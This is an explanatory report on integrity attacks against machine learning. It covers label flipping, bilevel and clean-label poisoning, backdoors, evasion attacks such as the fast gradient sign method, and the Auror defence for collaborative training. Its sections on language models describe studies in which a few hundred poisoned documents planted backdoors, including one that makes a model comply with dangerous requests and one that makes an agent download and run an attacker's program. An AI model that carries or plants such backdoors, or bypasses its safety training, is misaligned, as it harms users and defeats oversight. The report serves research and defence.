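# Integrity attacks on machine learning during training and prediction, and the Auror defence against poisoning in collaborative training

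## What are integrity attacks on machine learning?

An integrity attack on a machine-learning model is a deliberate attempt to make the model's outputs wrong. Attackers can corrupt the model's training data, which is called poisoning, or alter the inputs to the trained model, which is called evasion. For example, a spammer can poison a spam filter by getting his advertisements into its training data labelled as genuine mail, or evade it by misspelling a telltale word.

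The study of these attacks, called adversarial machine learning, grew out of computer security. Researchers built the first known poisoning attack in 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms, and attacks on spam filters followed in 2008. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives this history and reports more than 11,000 papers on the subject from 2021 to July 2024.

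Poisoning is especially hard to defend against in collaborative training, where many people or organisations help train one shared model, each using data that nobody else sees. Whoever runs the model therefore cannot inspect the data for poison. Auror, a defence from 2016, tries to identify hostile contributors from the numbers they send in. Training a very small model by hand shows what those numbers are.

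### A classifier and how it learns

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one of a fixed set of labels. Imagine a spam filter that looks at one thing only: x, the number of times the word "prize" appears in a message. It computes

score = w · x + b

and outputs "spam" if the score is above 0.5 and "genuine" otherwise. The numbers w and b are the model's parameters. A neural network has a far more elaborate formula and may have billions of parameters, but it learns on the same principle.

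Training means choosing the parameters. Someone collects example messages with their correct labels (1 for spam, 0 for genuine), and a loss function, commonly the squared error (score − label)², measures how far each score is from its label. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) describes learning as a search for the function with the smallest total loss over the training examples.

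Suppose w is 0.1 and b is 0.2, and the next training message is spam that contains "prize" twice. The score is 0.4, so the filter misclassifies the message, with a loss of 0.36. The gradient lists the slope of the loss for each parameter, which is the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases slightly. The slope for w is 2 × (0.4 − 1) × 2 = −2.4, and the slope for b is 2 × (0.4 − 1) = −1.2. Both are negative, so raising either parameter lowers the loss. Gradient descent moves every parameter a small step against its slope. With a step size of 0.05, w rises to 0.22 and b to 0.26. The same message now scores 0.70, so the filter classifies it as spam, and the loss falls to 0.09.

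The exact gradient for a whole training set averages these slopes over every message in it, which is slow when there are millions. Stochastic gradient descent instead bases each step on one message or a small batch drawn at random, and repeats this for thousands of steps. Any single step may be poor, but on average the steps go in the right direction. In collaborative training, participants do these calculations on their own machines with their own data, then send a server an update, which is a list of the slopes or the resulting parameter changes.

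After training, the parameters stay fixed and the model only applies its formula to new messages. This second phase is called prediction, or inference in many papers. Before deployment, developers usually check the model on test messages not used in training, and its accuracy is the share of those it labels correctly. In *SoK*, a survey of machine-learning security, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) point out that this check assumes the training data, the test data and the inputs after deployment all come from the same distribution. They argue that most attacks work by breaking that assumption, either in training or in prediction.

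### Two places to attack

The small filter can illustrate both. Suppose it starts again with w at 0.1 and b at 0.2, but an attacker has added the same spam message to the training set with the label 0. The score is still 0.4, but the loss now measures the distance from 0, so the slopes are +1.6 and +0.8, and the same step lowers w to 0.02 and b to 0.16. The message now scores 0.20. One false label has moved the filter away from the truth, even though the training procedure worked correctly. This is label flipping, the simplest form of data poisoning.

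In an evasion attack, the spammer leaves the correctly trained filter unchanged, with w at 0.22 and b at 0.26, and alters the message instead. If the spammer writes "prize" once and "pr1ze" once, x is 1, the score is 0.48, and the message gets through. Researchers call such an altered input an adversarial example. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a behaviour during training and sets it off during prediction by putting a trigger in the input.

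Barreno and colleagues gave the field a vocabulary for this in 2006, and Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, revised it. They sort attacks along three axes:

- Influence. A causative attack changes the training data and so changes the model. An exploratory attack leaves training alone and probes or sidesteps the model that came out of it.
- Specificity. A targeted attack is after one input or a small set. An indiscriminate attack is content with errors over a very broad class. The authors treat this as a continuous spectrum.
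- Security violation. In an integrity attack, harmful inputs pass as harmless. In an availability attack, the system makes so many mistakes that people can no longer use it.

Poisoning is causative, and evasion is the exploratory kind of integrity attack. SpamBayes is a spam filter that scores each word by how often it has appeared in spam. Huang and colleagues describe a "dictionary attack" on it, in which the attacker sends messages containing a huge vocabulary. When the victim's filter trains on these messages as spam, the spam score of every word in them rises, and the filter starts to remove ordinary mail. The attack is causative and indiscriminate, and Huang and colleagues class it as an attack on availability because it harms legitimate mail. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues found that controlling 1% of the training messages was enough to make the filter useless.

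A "focused attack" on the same filter uses only the words the attacker expects in one email. An unscrupulous firm might do this to keep a rival from receiving an order. The attack is causative and targeted, but the authors still classify it as an availability attack.

In one example of a causative integrity attack, an attacker targets a network monitoring system by adding junk traffic along a route during training, so that the detector adapts to large swings in traffic there. When the attacker later floods that route in the actual attack, the detector is much less likely to raise an alarm.

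### The narrow and the broad sense of "integrity"

In these two papers, integrity attacks are those that cause false negatives, such as spam that reaches the inbox or an intrusion that the detector passes as normal. This definition suits filters, which separate harmful inputs from harmless ones, but it fits less well for models without that division. For example, a model that reads handwritten digits has no harmful class, so if an attacker makes it read 1 as 3, the error isn't obviously a false negative.

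NIST's 2025 edition distinguishes integrity from availability differently. Vassilev and colleagues define an integrity violation as interference that makes a system misperform and produce the predictions the adversary wants, and an availability breakdown as a disruption of other people's timely and reliable access to the system. Under these definitions, targeted and backdoor poisoning are attacks on integrity, while poisoning that damages the whole model indiscriminately is an attack on availability. The distinction depends on whether the attacker chose the errors, not on whether they are false negatives or false positives. The focused attack on SpamBayes therefore seems to be an integrity violation, although Huang and colleagues call it an attack on availability.

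The NIST categories are not entirely clear-cut either. Its availability attacks include one on detectors for industrial control systems, in which the poisoned detector misses real attacks. Barreno and colleagues would have called that an integrity attack.

Other authors use the term more broadly. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) defines an integrity attack as anything that makes a system perform incorrectly "for some or all input". In conference slides on the NIST taxonomy, Vassilev summarizes integrity violations as "Cause incorrect model output", which is just as broad if taken literally.

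From here on, this report uses "integrity attack" in the broad sense, which covers both a general loss of accuracy and errors of the attacker's choosing. It does so because both kinds of damage arrive through the updates in collaborative training, and a server has to guard against both to keep hostile participants out. The term excludes attacks that only slow a model down or increase its energy use.

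Integrity attacks are also distinct from privacy attacks, which Huang and colleagues added to the taxonomy in 2011. In a privacy attack, the attacker wants information, such as whether a certain patient's record was in the training data or what the model's parameters are. The attack can succeed even if every output stays correct. But an attacker can combine the two by extracting a copy of a model and using it to work out how to fool the original.

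### What an attacker knows and controls

Huang and colleagues distinguish between an attacker's knowledge of the learning algorithm, of the features the model uses (the count of "prize", in the example above) and of the data. They advise designers to assume that the algorithm is public, following the principle from cryptography that a system should not depend on unrealistic secrecy. Data are easier to protect than the algorithm.

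*Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, uses the now common labels for how much an attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including the trained parameters. In a black-box attack, he knows almost nothing but can send inputs and see the outputs. Gray-box covers everything in between. White-box knowledge is rare in practice, according to the 2020 survey, though an insider may have it and an outsider may be able to reconstruct the model by querying it. Vassilev and colleagues still see reason to study white-box attacks because they test a defence against the worst case.

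An attacker who knew only what language the victim wrote in could make the SpamBayes filter unusable, and knowing more about the victim's mail mostly allowed a shorter dictionary. Against the network detector, an attacker who could see the traffic at a single entry point, and who raised average traffic by 10%, got 28% of his later floods past it, compared with 3.67% without poisoning.

Attackers differ in what they can control as well as in what they know. Huang and colleagues distinguish an attacker who can insert a few data points of any kind from one who can alter many data points, but only slightly. The spammer is the first kind, because he writes whole messages but cannot change anyone else's. The attacker on the network is the second, because he shares every link with other people's traffic. Some attackers can also set the labels. NIST's list of capabilities also includes control of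 the source code, control of the model's parameters, and the ability to send queries.

Shen, Tople and Saxena (2016), in *AUROR*, assume that hostile participants in collaborative training know the learning algorithm, can change their own data however they like and can conspire with one another, but make up less than half of all participants. They cannot see the honest participants' data, so they cannot work out in advance what the shared model will look like.

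### Measuring the damage

Shen and colleagues use two measures, and later work on collaborative training needs both. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants the model to give certain inputs, called the source inputs, a particular label, called the target.

attack success rate = (source inputs that receive the target label ÷ all source inputs) × 100

accuracy drop = accuracy of the model without an attack − accuracy of the poisoned model

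The drop is in percentage points. The same subtraction, applied to a defended model, gives the damage that remains.

The two can differ completely. Suppose a model sorts photographs of traffic signs into ten kinds, and the test set has 1,000 photographs of each. The figures below are invented. The attacker in the last two rows wants the model to classify stop signs as speed-limit signs.

| Model | Correct out of 10,000 | Accuracy | Accuracy drop | Stop signs that come out as speed limits |
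|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 9,600 | 96.0% | – | 4 of 1,000 (0.4%) |
| Indiscriminate poisoning | 7,000 | 70.0% | 26.0 | 35 of 1,000 (3.5%) |
| Attack on every stop sign | 8,670 | 86.7% | 9.3 | 950 of 1,000 (95%) |
| Attack on the stop sign at one junction | 9,553 | 95.5% | 0.5 | 47 of that sign's 50 photographs (94%) |

The indiscriminate attack reduces accuracy the most and would be the easiest to notice. Vassilev and colleagues also note that real attacks of this kind usually show up in routine performance figures. The last row is worrying because the model misreads that particular stop sign almost every time, but accuracy falls by only half a point, which a developer might easily put down to an unlucky training run.

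Papernot and colleagues explain that accuracy is an average over the distribution of inputs, so a model can be badly wrong on inputs that are rare in that distribution and still score very well. In principle it could score 100%, and an attacker is free to choose the rare inputs on which it fails.

Some targeted attacks noticeably lower a model's overall accuracy. When 30% of participants were malicious, Shen and colleagues measured an average accuracy drop of 24 percentage points on a task of recognising ten handwritten digits. Misclassifying only one of the ten digits could lower accuracy by about 10 points, so the attack seems to have caused many errors on other digits too.

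### IID and non-IID data

IID stands for "independent and identically distributed". In collaborative training, the data are IID if every participant's examples follow the same distribution, as they would if someone shuffled a pile of handwritten digits and dealt them out. They are non-IID if the distributions differ, for instance if one participant holds only zeros and ones while another holds mostly sevens. Data that people generate are often non-IID, since people differ in what they write, photograph and buy.

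Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2019) report in *Shielding Collaborative Learning* that existing methods of detecting poisoned updates fail against newer attacks, particularly when the data are non-IID. They were proposing their own defence, which is a reason for some caution, but the spam filter shows why detection is difficult. Suppose one honest participant is the secretary of a lottery club, whose genuine mail often mentions prizes. A genuine message containing "prize" twice, with label 0, produces slopes of +1.6 and +0.8, the same as the attacker's flipped label produced. A server that sees only the slopes cannot tell from that one update whether the secretary or the attacker sent it.

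## How does tampering with training data change a model's predictions?

A classifier even simpler than the spam filter could take the mean of each class in its training data and give every new value the label of the nearer mean. If class A contains the values 1, 2 and 3 and class B contains 7, 8 and 9, the means are 2 and 8, and the boundary is halfway between them, at 5. An attacker now adds a single value, 20, labelled A. The mean of A rises to (1 + 2 + 3 + 20) ÷ 4 = 6.5, and the boundary moves to 7.25. The B value 7 is now below the boundary, so the classifier labels it A.

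The poisoned classifier labels 20 itself as B, because 20 is closer to 8 than to 6.5. This doesn't hurt the attack, which only needed to move the boundary past 7.

More clean data would have weakened the attack. With 300 genuine A values averaging 2, the same 20 would raise the mean only to 2.06 and the boundary to 5.03. Much of the research on poisoning language models assumed that clean data would dilute the poison in a similar way, so an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training data. Experiments published in 2025 cast serious doubt on that assumption.

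### Label flipping

To flip labels, as in the spam-filter example, an attacker needs some control over the labelling but doesn't need to know anything about the model. A hired annotator has this control, and so does a mail user who clicks "not spam".

An attacker can do more damage by choosing which labels to flip. In the nearest-mean example, relabelling the value 7 as A moves the boundary to 5.875, while relabelling 9 moves it only to 5.625. Neither flip causes an error on the six genuine values. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) describes an algorithm by Xiao and Eckert that searches for the most damaging flips against a support vector machine, a classifier that places its boundary to leave the widest possible gap between two classes.

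### Poisoning as a two-level optimisation

An attacker who can insert new examples has more freedom, because he can choose values that no honest source would produce. If he adds one value x labelled A, the boundary lies at 4.75 + x/8, so he can work out that anything above 18 will push it past 7. Most classifiers have no such convenient formula. To choose the best poison, the attacker has to predict how the victim's whole training run will respond to it:

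maximise over x: L_val(θ*(x))

where θ*(x) = the θ that minimises L_train(D ∪ {(x, y)})

Here D is the clean training set, (x, y) is the inserted example with its label, θ is the model's parameters, L_train is the loss on the training data and L_val is the loss on separate validation examples. The lower line describes the victim's ordinary training, and the upper line describes the attacker's choice of x. Each candidate x gives a different trained model, so the attacker's optimisation problem contains the victim's.

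*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) describes an attack that uses gradient ascent to find a poisoned training example that raises the model's validation loss. A support vector machine's decision boundary shifts smoothly when one training example changes slightly, so the attacker can calculate which small change to the poisoned example would raise the loss fastest. The attacker makes that change, updates the trained model and repeats the calculation.

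They tested the method on pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1, using 100 training images at a time. In their example runs, inserting one image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. Each attack started from a genuine image with its label flipped, which raised the error rate much less than the final image did. The final images looked like blends of the two digits, such as a 7 whose lower stroke had straightened towards a 1.

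A single image caused this large jump, but it made up about 1% of the data, and results varied a good deal between runs. Biggio and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows both the learning algorithm and the victim's training data. They admit that knowing the data is generally unrealistic, and suggest that an attacker could use substitute data from the same distribution.

The method is hard to apply to deep neural networks, where the inner problem is a long training run with millions of parameters. According to *MetaPoison* (2020), early failures led one team to conclude that neural networks resist poisoning better than other learning algorithms do. *MetaPoison* approximates the two-level problem well enough to poison networks that the victim trains from scratch, without using any false labels.

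### Clean-label poisoning

A person checking the training set would probably notice a 7 labelled as a 1. In clean-label poisoning, every label looks correct to a person, so the attacker doesn't need to control the labelling. He could leave a poisoned picture on a website and wait for someone to collect it.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, explain how this can work. Before its last layer picks a class, an image classifier converts the picture into a list of numbers, called features. Suppose the attacker wants the model to classify one particular photograph of a fish as a dog. He takes a photograph of a dog and alters it so slightly that people still see the same dog, while its features become almost the same as those of the fish. The altered picture p is the x that minimises

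‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

where t is the target (the fish), b is the base image (the dog) and f gives an image's features. The left-hand term pulls the features towards the fish, and the right-hand term, weighted by β, keeps the picture looking like the dog. An annotator labels the poison "dog", quite properly. In training, the model adjusts its boundary so that those features count as a dog, and the real fish, which nobody has altered, ends up on the same side.

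Shafahi and colleagues tested this attack on transfer learning, which reuses a trained network and retrains only its last layer. They ran it 1,099 times, each time with a different target and one poisoned image among 1,801 training images. The model misclassified the target every time, with a median confidence of 99.6%, and its overall accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average from 99.5%. But the set-up favoured the attacker because the last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights, more than the number of training images, so it was bound to fit every image perfectly, including the poisoned one.

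When the victim retrains every layer, a single poisoned image fails because the earlier layers adjust until the altered dog's features resemble a dog's again, while the fish's features stay where they were. Shafahi and colleagues overcame this by using about 50 poisoned images made from different base images, each with a faint overlay of the target. The attack then succeeded about 60% of the time on a bird-against-dog task, and 70% of the time against airplane images that were already hard for the model to classify.

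The attacker in these experiments doesn't know the training data but does know the network and its parameters, which is plausible when the victim starts from a well-known public model. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, 2019) relaxes the need to know the network by using poisons that also work on models the attacker hasn't seen. The attacker must still choose a target before training, and the attack causes only that one image to be misclassified.

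### Backdoors

A backdoor is more flexible because it works on any input that contains the trigger, though the attacker usually has to put it there.

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) is the standard early demonstration. It describes a company that pays an outside firm to train its image classifier, then checks the result on its own test images. The firm is hostile and controls the whole training process. It adds copies of training images with a small mark in the corner and a false label, then trains the network as usual. The network learns the real task from the clean images and learns to associate the mark with the false label from the altered copies.

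Gu and colleagues tested their attack on handwritten digits, using all 90 combinations of a true digit and a false one. More than 99.9% of the marked images were classified as the false digit, while the error rate on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. The attack still succeeded when marked images made up only 10% of the training set.

They then trained a detector for American traffic signs to classify stop signs as speed-limit signs whenever a small sticker was present. It did so for 90% to 94% of stop signs, depending on which of three stickers they used. When they photographed a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it, the model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Average accuracy on clean images stayed between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a model trained on untampered data. But with one of the stickers, accuracy on clean speed-limit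 signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, which a buyer who checked each class separately might well have noticed.

The backdoor also partly survived retraining. When Gu and colleagues adapted the backdoored American model to Swedish signs using only clean images, it scored 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. A model without the backdoor, adapted in the same way, scored 72.7% and 70.2%.

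Gu and colleagues argue that the poisoning attack Shen and colleagues tried in the Auror paper would probably show up on a validation set, because the model misclassifies an entire class, whereas a backdoored model passes validation and fails later. They concede that their own attacker is more powerful. But a backdoor doesn't always require control of the training process. Shafahi and colleagues cite 2017 work by Chen and colleagues in which about 50 poisoned training examples were enough to plant one.

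### How much poison is needed?

The question is urgent for large language models because in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, they learn from enormous amounts of public web text, and anyone can publish a web page. Earlier experiments assumed that the attacker controls 0.1% of the text. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), that is 260 million tokens, which would be a lot to write and plant.

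Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attack's success depends on the percentage of training data that is poisoned. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text at random. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, and repeated every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

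The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random tokens. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is high when the words in a text are improbable given the words before them. They considered the attack a clear success if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

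With 100 documents, the attack failed. With 250, it worked at every size:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents | Rise in perplexity late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400–500 |

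The perplexity figures are approximate, read from the charts Anthropic published with its summary of the study. The smallest model was the least affected, though the poison made up the largest share of its data. With 500 poisoned documents, the results for the four model sizes were hard to tell apart. Halving or doubling the amount of clean text made little difference to how many poisoned documents it took for the backdoor to appear.

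In the nearest-mean example, each of the 300 clean values diluted the poison by pulling the mean back towards 2. In a language model, however, the trigger hardly ever occurs in clean text, so most clean documents probably do little to weaken its link with gibberish. Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset any dilution.

They tested the finding on a different backdoor, which makes a model switch from English to German. They continued pretraining Pythia, an openly published model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a halfway point on data with between 0.1% and 5% poison. Again, the number of poisoned examples the model saw mattered far more than the percentage. Packing them densely into the same training batches made each one less effective, perhaps because the model then takes fewer separate steps towards the backdoor.

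The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. One backdoor made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, comply with dangerous requests that it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples this backdoor required. In a language-switching test on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for the attack to succeed over 80% of the time at every dataset size.

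The number of poisoned examples needed is nearly constant, but it rises slightly as the amount of clean data grows. According to the curve that Souly and colleagues fitted to the GPT-3.5-turbo results, a hundredfold increase in clean data adds about five poisoned examples. They warn that other equations would fit about as well. Training settings can matter more than the amount of data. When they reduced the size of the training steps by a factor of 16, the number needed rose from 20 to 90.

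### What the 250 documents do not show

A backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish after a trigger is a nuisance, and probably one of the easier kinds to plant. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the same numbers would hold for backdoors that insert vulnerable code or bypass safety training, which earlier research found harder to plant. The fine-tuning experiment did bypass safety training, but an attacker would need access to a fine-tuning dataset, and those are usually much better guarded than the web.

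*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) raises the same objection about secret data theft, and adds that 13 billion parameters is far smaller than today's leading models. It accepts that the study makes poisoning more plausible, but says no one has shown that 250 documents can plant a complex behaviour in a leading model. That seems fair, because a trend across a twentyfold range of sizes is good evidence about slightly larger models but weaker evidence about models many times larger.

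Souly and colleagues did not test a realistic attack from start to finish, but their follow-up tests suggest that backdoors can be fragile. Further clean pretraining slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Fine-tuning on German questions with English answers, a stand-in for safety training, nearly eliminated it in Pythia. In GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. This fine-tuning didn't require knowing the trigger, but it did require knowing what kind of bad behaviour to train against.

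In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more harmful backdoor. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text of three models, then used only clean data to turn each one into an agent that types commands on a computer. When the trigger appeared, the agent was meant to download and run the attacker's program. With a trigger that can occur in ordinary use, the attack succeeded on 13.1% of prompts for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. With a rare string as the trigger, the attack succeeded on only 10.5% of prompts for the 4-billion-parameter model. They counted a prompt as a success if the agent misbehaved at least once in 32 attempts, so the chance on any single attempt is lower.

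The poisoned agents almost never ran the command without the trigger, and they scored as well as unpoisoned agents on ordinary tests. Fine-tuning on clean data doesn't reliably remove a backdoor, and among the model sizes tested, the larger models retained it better.

This experiment doesn't quite replicate the 2025 result. All three models trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so it didn't test whether more clean text would have helped. The main runs also used about 100 million tokens of poison, compared with 420,000 in the 250 documents. However, the 4-billion-parameter model still misbehaved on some prompts when poison made up 0.0005% of the training data. That is about 500,000 tokens, close to the amount that produced gibberish in 2025. Javier Rando and Nicholas Carlini worked on both studies, so independent confirmation would be welcome.

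*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found the opposite effect of model size. Its poison consists of comments in public discussions that favour, for example, one company or product over another, and there is no trigger. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the resulting bias after fine-tuning, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. Perhaps fine-tuning weakens a general preference more easily because the preference affects ordinary answers, while a backdoor has no effect until its trigger appears. This is only a guess, because the two studies differ in many other ways.

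*PoisonForge* (2026) tests 12 open models with poison in 1% of the data that teaches them to follow instructions. Eleven of the 12 had attack success rates above 70% in their most vulnerable configurations. The design of the poison affected the results more than the size of the model did, so a developer who tests only one kind of poison could badly underestimate the danger.

The percentage still matters to an attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share ε of the pretraining text and measured the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, Δ. They found that it roughly follows

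Δ ≈ C · ε^a

where C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. In a simple, smooth model, a would be 2. Poison would shift the parameters by an amount proportional to ε, and since the loss is flat at its lowest point, it would rise with the square of that shift. Halving the poison would then cut the damage to a quarter. The measured exponents weren't whole numbers. Halder and colleagues attribute this to rare but informative examples, which are hard to keep without also letting poison through. Their experiments used larger shares of poison than backdoor studies do, and they didn't test backdoors.

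### Defences for a trainer who can see the data

A trainer who holds the training data can look for poison before training, which the server in collaborative training can't do. The simplest method is to filter out unusual examples. In the nearest-mean example, the median of the A values 1, 2, 3 and 20 is 2.5, so a rule that drops everything more than 3 away from the median removes the 20. A value of 5.5 would still pass, but adding it moves the boundary only to about 5.4 and causes no error. But the filter also drops rare genuine examples, such as the lottery club secretary's mail.

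Filters work best against poison that looks unlike normal text. A document that breaks off into random tokens is easy to detect statistically, so a careful developer would probably catch the 250 documents in the 2025 study by Souly and colleagues. But the poison that worked best for Hu and colleagues reads like ordinary technical prose. Souly and colleagues also cite a 2025 paper by Bouaziz and colleagues in which a model learns a secret response that never appears in its training data, so searching the data for that response would find nothing.

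Another kind of filter trains the model with and without a given example and rejects the example if including it lowers accuracy. This method is suited to indiscriminate poisoning, but Shafahi and colleagues point out that it misses clean-label poison because such poison leaves overall accuracy almost unchanged.

Activation clustering instead examines activity inside the trained model. The trainer runs all the training examples with a given label through the network, records the activity of its last hidden layer, and splits the examples into two clusters based on that activity. If some of the "speed limit" images are really stop signs with stickers, the network processes them differently from real speed limit signs, so they should form their own cluster. Gu and colleagues found support for this idea in their traffic-sign model, where certain groups of neurons were active only when the trigger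 was present.

The method has limits. In the clean-label experiments where every layer was retrained, the features of the single poisoned example moved back among those of its own class, so a clustering algorithm would have had little to separate. The method also needs class labels, which web text lacks, and 250 poisoned documents among hundreds of millions would form a very small cluster.

Provenance means keeping track of where data came from and whether they have changed since. This matters because many large datasets are only lists of web addresses. In a split-view attack, the attacker takes over some of those addresses after the list is compiled, so people who download the data later get something different from what the compilers saw. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an estimate that poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million captioned images,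 this way would cost about $60. If the compilers publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each file, anyone can detect the swap, but not poisoning that was there from the start. Souly and colleagues cite another estimate, that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia, a source people don't normally suspect.

Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, who can inspect the data and the model after the attacker has acted. It also thinks that getting pages into a dataset at all has always limited attackers more than the number of pages they need. Both points are reasonable, but the defender benefits only if inspection works, and recent evidence that it does is thin. *PoisonForge* leaves testing defences to later work. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) concludes, in the words of its subtitle, that poisoning "can survive data-level defences". Souly and colleagues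 call for defences that work against a small, fixed number of poisoned examples in a huge dataset.

A certified bound guarantees that no attack within a stated budget can do more than a stated amount of harm, including attacks that nobody has thought of yet. Suppose the trainer of the nearest-mean classifier rejects all values outside 0 to 10, and the attacker can add at most two values. The attacker can raise the boundary no higher than 6.6, by adding two 10s to A, and lower it no further than 3.4, by adding two 0s to B. All six genuine values therefore keep their correct labels under any attack within this budget. If the attacker could add a third 10 to A, the boundary would reach 7 and the guarantee would no longer hold.

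Certified defences against training-data tampering tend to give weak guarantees for realistic models. Shafahi and colleagues cite a 2017 study of such defences by Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, in which an attacker who could alter 3% of the training data reduced accuracy by 11 percentage points despite strong defences.

Voting gives a stronger guarantee. The trainer uses a fixed rule to divide the examples into, say, 50 groups, trains a separate model on each group, and has the models vote on every prediction. Each poisoned example can affect only one model. If the vote is 40 to 10, an attacker would have to change at least 15 votes to erase the lead, so 14 poisoned examples can't change the result. But each model is trained on only a fiftieth of the data, so it will usually be less accurate. To withstand 250 poisoned documents, a developer would need at least 501 language models, even if they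 all agreed before the attack. Dividing the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest model in the 2025 study would give each of them only about half a billion.

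## How can a small change to an input produce a wrong prediction?

A model trained on clean data still makes mistakes, and an evasion attacker only has to find one. A spammer can search by hand, trying misspellings such as "pr1ze" until a message gets through. In 2013, two research groups described ways to automate this search.

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper they first presented in 2013, attacked software that detects malicious PDF files. The detectors counted how often each of about 100 keywords appeared in a file and turned the counts into a score, with a positive score meaning "malicious". Removing a keyword tends to corrupt a PDF, but adding one is easy. The attacker therefore solves this problem:

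minimise over x: g(x)

subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max and x ≥ x⁰

Here x⁰ holds the malicious file's original keyword counts, x holds the altered counts, g is the detector's score, and d is the number of keywords added. The attacker uses gradient descent, as in training, but changes the input and keeps the parameters fixed. In the spam filter with w at 0.22, the score's slope with respect to x is 0.22, so each "prize" the spammer removes lowers the score by 0.22.

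Adding 5 to 10 keywords was almost always enough to get a malicious file past a linear support vector machine. The added keywords did not change what the file did when someone opened it.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same weakness in deep networks that recognise images. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make the network give it a chosen label. For every network and image they tried, they found one that people could hardly see. One network labelled a series of slightly altered photographs "ostrich".

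Random noise is far less harmful than adversarial changes. Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, and a network still classified 51% correctly. It got none of the adversarial digits right, although the changes to those were about a sixteenth of the size. The group suspected that adversarial examples lie in small, improbable "pockets" that random noise rarely hits. A year later, two of them co-wrote a paper arguing against this idea.

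### Many small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, start with a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. A handwritten digit in the standard MNIST collection has 784 pixels, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Suppose the weights have an average size of 0.05, some positive and some negative. An attacker changes every pixel by 0.1, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Each pixel then raises the score by only 0.005 on average, but together they raise it by

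ε · m · n = 0.1 × 0.05 × 784 = 3.92

where ε is the change per pixel, m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixels. If the model turns its score into a probability with the usual logistic function, a shift of 3.92 can take it from 88% confidence in the right answer to 88% confidence in the wrong one.

Suppose instead that the changes are just as large but go up or down at random, so their effects mostly cancel out. If every weight has size 0.05, the typical shift in the score is 0.1 × 0.05 × √784 = 0.14, which is 28 times smaller than the deliberate shift. This ratio increases with the size of the image, because the deliberate shift grows with n and the random one only with √n. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, the deliberate shift is about 388 times larger than the random one.

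The attacker therefore only has to move the input in roughly the right direction, rather than find a precise point in a small pocket of inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks have the same problem because designers build them from almost linear components to make them easier to train.

### Following the gradient

The argument leads to a very quick attack, the fast gradient sign method:

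x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

J is the loss, θ the model's parameters, x the image and y its correct label. The gradient ∇ₓ J gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, so every pixel moves by ε in the direction that raises the loss. The attack needs only one gradient calculation, whereas Szegedy and colleagues had used a slow search for each image.

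With ε at 0.25, the method made a neural network misclassify 89.4% of MNIST digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. The change is visible, but people can still read the digits. An ε of 0.1 gave an error rate of 87% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, frogs and trucks.

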